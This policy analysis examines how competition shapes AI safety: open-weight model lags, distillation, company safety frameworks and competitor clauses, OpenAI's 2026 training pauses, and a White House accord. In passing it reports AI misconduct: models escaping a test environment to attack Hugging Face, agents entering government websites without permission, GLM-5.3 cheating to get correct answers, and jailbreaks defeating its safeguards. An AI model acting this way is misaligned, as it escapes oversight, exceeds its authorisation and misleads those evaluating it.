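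Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the main reasons businesses choose open weights, so most don't seem to be trying to escape safeguards. Closed developers are therefore mostly under pressure to compete on price. A developer can still lower its safety standards by cutting its testing budget in response, but it has no particular reason to remove a filter against biological weapons.

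### How far behind the open models are

Some developers might say that a safeguard achieves nothing if a free model offers the same capability without it. Whether they are right depends first on how long a free model takes to catch up. Besides AISI's, the main estimates come from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in publications including *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and from the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*.

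| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
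| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that open models' lag behind closed models in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test.

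All these figures measure how old a closed model was when an open model matched it, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index, had equalled a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

### Whether a safeguard is pointless if the capability is free elsewhere

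Suppose unrestricted access to a closed model's new hacking ability would cause $50 million of extra damage a month. Restricting access prevents $300 million of damage if an equally capable open model arrives after six months, or $150 million if it arrives after three. Defenders can also use the delay to repair software. If their repairs halve the later damage, the restriction saves another $25 million a month after the open model arrives.

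Something close to this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months later, on August 25, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview, which came out less than five months before it.

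Researchers disagree about how much harm the release did. In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open from the start, because little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. By then, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website. The disclosures don't show how much harm the release did, because defenders also find and report flaws, often with closed models.

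The argument is therefore fairly strong for a developer's old models and weak for its newest one. If open models stay six months behind, a closed developer's latest model always has abilities that nobody can download. A developer also has to make the argument separately for each danger. AISI warns that its results on hacking don't carry over to other abilities, so a developer can't cite them to justify dropping a biological weapons filter.

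The availability of open-weight models can justify weaker protection against theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than one anyone can download for free. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, requires protection of unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market.

A developer can justify releasing an open-weight model by arguing that it adds little to what is already available, but when every developer uses this reasoning, the small gains can add up. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little. After ten such releases, the best open model is 63% more capable than the best one at the start, and nobody can recall the released weights.

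### What official tests found

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. It resisted every publicly known attempt to hijack it through text planted in emails, calendars and documents. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards.

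The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It did not take full control of its target in any of 41 separate exercises, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

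These results measure the safeguards that come with the model, which an attacker can remove. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, comes closer to measuring the worst case. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even these versions did worse than o3, a closed model that fell below the company's "High" danger level for biology. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it was right to test for the worst case because it couldn't reverse the release.

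### How openness could raise standards

Anyone with enough computing power can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had broken instructions and cheated to get correct answers. AISI also uses open weights for safety research that requires access to a model's internals. But scrutiny raises standards only if someone acts on the findings. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks, and two months later Fasano and colleagues found weak safeguards in its successor.

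Developers can share safety tools in the same way. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is an open-weight model that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, so a small company can add a filter without building one.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. A business that runs its own copy of a model need not worry that the supplier will change or withdraw it. This protects the business if the supplier becomes careless, but also lets it ignore safety updates.

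A free substitute can also reduce the profit from releasing first. In the opening game of the racing models, an early release gained a developer 30 in sales and added 10 in expected losses from accidents. If those sales came in evenly over 24 months, and open models wiped out the profit after six, the gain would fall to 7.5, less than the expected losses, and both developers would do better to wait. But a free substitute also means that a delay uses up more of the time in which a developer can profit. A three-month delay takes up an eighth of a 24-month period but half of a six-month one. Open models therefore weaken the incentive to beat a closed rival while strengthening the incentive to earn money before the open models arrive.

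### If every lab published its findings at once

Gan finds a much stronger effect in an ideal case, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead. This removes the commercial contest, which accounts for most of the racing in his model.

It also removes the externality, because a lab no longer keeps the whole benefit of its speed while counting only part of the danger. With *N* labs on a shared frontier, one lab's extra research moves everyone forward, but by only 1/*N* as much. If *H*′ is the danger that extra research would add if all the labs did it, τ the months it would save and *r* the value of a month saved, a lab stops adding research when

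*H*′/*N* = *r*τ/*N*, so *H*′/τ = *r*

*N* cancels out, leaving the condition that a common rule for all labs would satisfy. In Gan's example, where the cumulative hazard at full speed is about 1.39, a racing lab delays another month only if doing so cuts that total by at least 0.083. If the labs stop racing but still work separately, the threshold falls to 0.0075. Immediate publication lowers it to 0.0025.

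Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this.

- They come late. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long. With Gan's numbers, a three-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by about 1.25, and a one-year lead by about 2.5.
- Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

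Releasing weights also differs from the research sharing in Gan's model because a developer can publish weights without explaining how it made them. The labs that publish most are behind, so the leaders can use the published work and keep their own findings secret. And the catastrophe in Gan's model comes from AI that escapes control, not from people misusing downloaded weights. The result is a good reason to consider sharing research among all leading labs, but it only weakly supports any single company's open release.

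### Which developers hold models back

Of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index known mainly for open-weight models, only Meta had a safety framework in June 2026. Transformer had earlier criticised DeepSeek for skipping safety tests on its V3.2 model. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy that grades each model separately for hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes three levels.

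| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Analysis of danger limits, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As above, and only with a documented safety margin |

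DeepSeek's safety policy assigns models risk levels relative to the capabilities that are already freely available. If a rival publishes a stronger model without testing it, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek partly guards against this by also recording how much a release adds to the cumulative risk.

DeepSeek's tests without guardrails are an improvement for a company that releases its models openly. But 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes them as tests without the filters on DeepSeek's servers. An attacker could also remove the refusals trained into the model, a possibility OpenAI tried to account for with gpt-oss. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its own management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when needed.

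Competition does not obviously explain the policy. The policy covers the same four risks that the EU's code of practice singles out, which suggests some EU influence even though DeepSeek has not signed the code. It also draws on a Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it appeared about a week after Concordia AI published the evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned.

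Other developers have held back models for different reasons.

- Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed the weights because of the hacking risk. The delay lasted less than two weeks.
- Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service. Webster thinks the motive was commercial, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. It went back to publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8.
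- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly, citing new safety concerns.

Chinese start-ups have strong reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Webster explains that these releases attract investors and staff, and that a chip shortage makes it hard to serve many customers while training the next model. Beijing could stop the releases but has not. Officials may expect American developers to run into any new danger first, which would give China time to react. The safety of Chinese models would then depend partly on whether American developers find and disclose problems.

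### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors this way. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing it on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Developers do commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself, but the dispute is about using it to copy a competitor's model against that competitor's terms.

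It is also unclear how much of the narrower gap distillation explains. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives more credit to Z.ai's skill and experience, and notes that Z.ai's researchers had released a large model by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 failed at the hardest attacks.

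Distillation affects closed developers much as open release does. It shortens their lead over rivals, who can copy the results of their research without paying for the safety tests that went with it.

Safety training probably survives distillation only in part. A new model can learn to refuse dangerous requests if the copied answers include refusals, but a developer that wants a model to program better will mostly collect solutions to programming problems. Distillation also doesn't copy the filters around the original model. GLM-5.2 has refused blunt questions about hacking but not the practical work, which is consistent with partial survival. It is also consistent with weak safety training by Z.ai and no distillation.

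An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would train one copy of a model on a safer model's programming answers and another on similar answers written by people, then compare how often each refused dangerous requests on other subjects. Even if the refusals carried over completely, users of an open-weight model could still remove them.

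## What AI companies did with their own safety commitments

Competition influenced how cautious AI developers were even before any of them had a safety framework. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for research instead of selling it, giving up a first-mover advantage. OpenAI took that advantage in November by releasing ChatGPT, which quickly gained more users than any other chatbot. Anthropic began selling Claude four months later, in March 2023, explaining that it was by then closer to what other companies already offered.

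Google had also held back a capable chatbot, partly to protect its reputation. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation on Google's response to ChatGPT. The company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of a race to the bottom, though these reviews dealt more with everyday harms than with catastrophes.

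### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic argues that competition can also raise standards, because a leading developer that adopts strict safeguards and still does well will put pressure on its rivals to do the same. In September 2023 it published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, partly to create this pressure. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2.

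Anthropic (2026) reviewed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) after two and a half years and counted its spread to other developers as a success. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted a policy of this kind. But most of the large developers published theirs around the time of an international summit on AI safety.

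| Framework | Published | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Bletchley Park, November 2023 |
| OpenAI (first draft) | December 2023 | Bletchley Park, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | Seoul, May 21–22, 2024 |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | February 3–10, 2025 | Paris, February 10–11, 2025 |

Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced in its reply that it was writing a framework. The sixteen companies that promised frameworks at Seoul had until the Paris summit to publish them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four large companies published within about a week of the deadline. Their frameworks would probably have appeared at more scattered times if they had mainly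 been copying a successful rival.

Government pressure therefore seems to explain much of when companies published their frameworks, while Anthropic and METR, the evaluation group that developed the idea, provided a template for others to copy. Customer demand probably had little influence, because the frameworks deal mainly with disasters that would hurt people other than the customers. Without penalties, government pressure did not work on every company. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) both promised at Seoul to publish a framework, but neither had done so when the Future of Life Institute graded them in June 2026.

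The filters against biological weapons are better evidence for Anthropic's argument. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include separate models, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says its own policy led it to develop them and the cost was reasonable. Other companies then added similar filters, though no law required them at the time. OpenAI did so for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but its models were also approaching the danger level in its own framework, so it might have added the filters without Anthropic's example.

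Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can bring some improvements. If customers complain that a model is untrustworthy and one company fixes the problem, its rivals have to fix it quickly too. But he argues that this doesn't solve what he calls the adoption problem, which is getting every relevant developer to work safely enough. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Adler wants laws to raise the minimum standard while competition improves the best practices.

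His objection matters most for catastrophes, because a single careless company can cause one. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year and a tenth has a 5% chance. The total risk is about 5.9%. If the nine careful companies halve their risk, the total falls only to 5.4%. If the tenth instead cuts its risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1%.

### From months of testing to days

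OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

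In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models instead of the months they once had. Some testers had less than a week with the o3 model. People involved blamed the pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

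Both explanations could be right. Software can run thousands of tests on a model overnight, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. A company that releases a model every two months also can't spend six months testing each one. But automation doesn't explain why the testing had to finish by a particular day in May. Of the publicly known changes to safety practice, the shorter tests best fit the race to the bottom, since the insiders' account, the launch date and the value of an early release all point to competition. However, this evidence comes mostly from anonymous employees of one company and doesn't cover testing times after 2025.

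Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. The company described the early version as experimental. Customers could use the model during those weeks, but outsiders could not check how Google had tested it.

### Clauses about competitors

A competitor clause lets a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic would then also invest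 significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under the framework Meta published the same month, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other models already posed might not count.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company,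 but it could still permit a large reduction. For example, if a rival blocked 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI would still meet that condition after dropping from 99% to 61%.

Three of the leading developers adopted these clauses over about six months, faster than the frameworks themselves had spread, so companies apparently copy each other's exceptions as well as their safeguards.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines the reasoning behind such clauses. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little danger. This holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as the company thinks, which is very hard for outsiders to verify. If the rival's model is weaker, a company that lowers its safeguards gives the terrorist help that the rival's model couldn't provide.

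Even if a company is right about its rival, that doesn't justify weakening its own protection against accidents, which tend to increase with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one of every million conversations with good safeguards and in five of every million with weak ones. A careless company handles a billion conversations a year and a careful one handles four billion, so together they cause about 9,000 cases a year. If the careful company weakens its safeguards to match, the total rises to 25,000.

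GovAI's analysis also describes two ways standards could fall across the industry. One careless release could lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once. Or companies could make a series of small reductions, each of which looks harmless beside the last, until the total risk has grown greatly without anybody noticing. Companies could avoid the second problem by measuring every change against a fixed starting point as well as against their current rivals.

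### What Anthropic's promise to pause became

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 removed this language and divided the policy's safeguards into two groups.

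Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do. It also promises that if a model could seriously sabotage the company's work, it will publish details of the model's capabilities and how it monitors them. The stricter measures, including protection against foreign states trying to steal a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will work towards these measures but doesn't promise to adopt them if other companies don't.

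The old policy set strict future safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors did less. The new one starts with looser safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. Williams and Freund praise this promise for supporting a race to the top. The cost condition makes the promise weakest for more expensive safeguards, which competition is most likely to stop a company from adopting alone.

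In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic will publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the existing danger, the report must be approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, such as new research on security, and will grade its own progress. The goals are not binding, and the risk reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances.

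Anthropic gave several reasons for the change.

- *Rivals.* If Anthropic stopped and others didn't, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.
- *Measurement.* Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer easily show that the risk was low. That didn't prove the risk was high, either. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.
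- *Politics.* Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, and federal action on safety had hardly begun.
- *Feasibility.* The think tank RAND had concluded that its highest level of protection against theft was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

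Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A broken promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and an actual pause would have warned the public and governments. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is too high and then defends the release, that will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to excuse weaker commitments of their own. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the old promise was firmer than it was.

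Defenders of the change can reply that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would really pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would break. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used its competitor clause, it would have had to argue that each release added little danger, even when that was untrue. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively but came to see the new version more favourably, provided that Anthropic carries it out well and other companies don't just copy the weaker parts.

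Anthropic said competition was one cause of the change, but a company with no rivals would also have struggled to interpret the biology tests. Anthropic wasn't losing customers at the time, so it seems to have acted mainly out of fear of what would happen if it paused. It announced the change on the day the defence secretary gave it an ultimatum over military use. That was probably a coincidence, because such a policy takes much longer to write than the dispute would have allowed.

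Williams and Freund pointed out that if competition keeps any one company from stopping alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for a law. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that existing transparency laws were not enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

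Six months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its own training. In July its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7 OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) confirms that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

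A written commitment and new information about danger explain OpenAI's two-week training pause better than competition does. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused development over safety before, and that its framework required a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face, although the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention its competitor clause, and chief executive Sam Altman said the company would "act unilaterally" until the whole field agreed on standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

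The pause also came when OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. In *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. A simple theory that companies take more risks when they fall behind would not have predicted this pause.

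The cost of the pause is harder to estimate. OpenAI's revenue had risen by about $1 billion in a quarter. If the pause delayed all further growth by two weeks, the company would lose roughly $150 million a quarter, or about 2% of its revenue. The immediate loss was probably smaller, because Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said that the pause would affect later ones. The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

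Some online commentators suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. 刘 notes that people outside OpenAI can hardly tell either of these from a real safety pause. An outside evaluator with access to the training records could tell the difference.

OpenAI paused its most advanced training again in September, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On September 28 it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. Customers care about agents that exceed their instructions, so competition may have created pressure for the delay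 as well as against it.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, after it had tightened security and cut off internet access. If both dates are right, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks before it told the public. During that time, rivals that might have slowed down in response could not have known whether OpenAI's training was still paused.

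### Four rivals call for a slowdown

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to "pace the frontier", meaning slow the rate at which the best models improve. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, agreed within an hour. Altman agreed ninety minutes after Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening.

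Pressure on the industry had been building. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Legislators wanted to act before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that a voluntary slowdown may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules written without its input. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements were a bid for regulations that would protect them from competitors.

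In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a national security specialist, describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in which each would be willing to slow down but fears that the others would take advantage. Investors added to the pressure. AI shares fell after the companies called for restraint, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said OpenAI would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

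Amodei wrote that the slowdown should not exceed American companies' lead over China, because Chinese developers would then pull ahead and endanger national security. With a six-month lead, the four companies could together accept a delay of up to six months. He hoped for agreements with China, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing before release would be harder to achieve, and a limit on how fast AI improves itself harder still.

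Anthropic also offered to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", regardless of what anyone else did. The evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch its safety practices from inside. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI's response is one of the clearest examples of a race to the top, because a competitor promised within days to copy a safety practice that no law required. The practice is also cheap, since ten evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, and they need not delay a release unless they find a problem. The promise to pause, which could have made a company lose its lead, spread less well and lasted only until February 2026 at Anthropic. So far, though, OpenAI has mainly copied a promise, and the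 practice won't be in place until evaluators are working at both companies and are free to publish what they find.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law allows any company to slow down by itself but is much stricter about agreements between competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to release fewer models or release them later would look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

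AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous may not be able to use their good intentions as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court ruled against it because the law assumes that competition is good for the public and doesn't let an industry decide otherwise for itself.

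Antitrust officials have reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting it. But antitrust officials can also discourage useful cooperation. In 2019 the department began to investigate four carmakers weeks after they agreed with California to keep reducing emissions. It closed the case in early 2020 without taking action.

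Developers can reduce the antitrust risk of a safety agreement by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the plan. Congress could also exempt such agreements. A government rule would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. That is right for OpenAI's own pauses and for giving outside evaluators access. It is less clear for the "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" that Amodei hoped the leading developers could establish, which he wanted the government to help coordinate.

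### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four layers:

1. Each company sets up strong internal controls on its most advanced models.
2. Its own staff monitor whether the controls work.
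3. An independent external auditor checks them as well.
4. A committee of the board of directors reviews the reports from both.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The text states that it may later make sense to turn them into law. On the same day, Trump promised not to limit AI development and said there would be no second place in the race with China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

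Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should rely so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

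The accord addresses one part of the competitive problem. All six companies accepted the same steps together, so none of them has to pay for an auditor while the other five don't. But the Chinese developers did not sign, and the six companies can still train and release models as fast as before. They can also shorten their tests and still meet all four conditions.

Few of the accord's commitments were due by early December. The White House had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external auditors, so the first full audits will probably come in 2027. The accord describes companies working in partnership with an auditor, which suggests that each company will choose its own. That arrangement led auditors in Gujarat to understate pollution.
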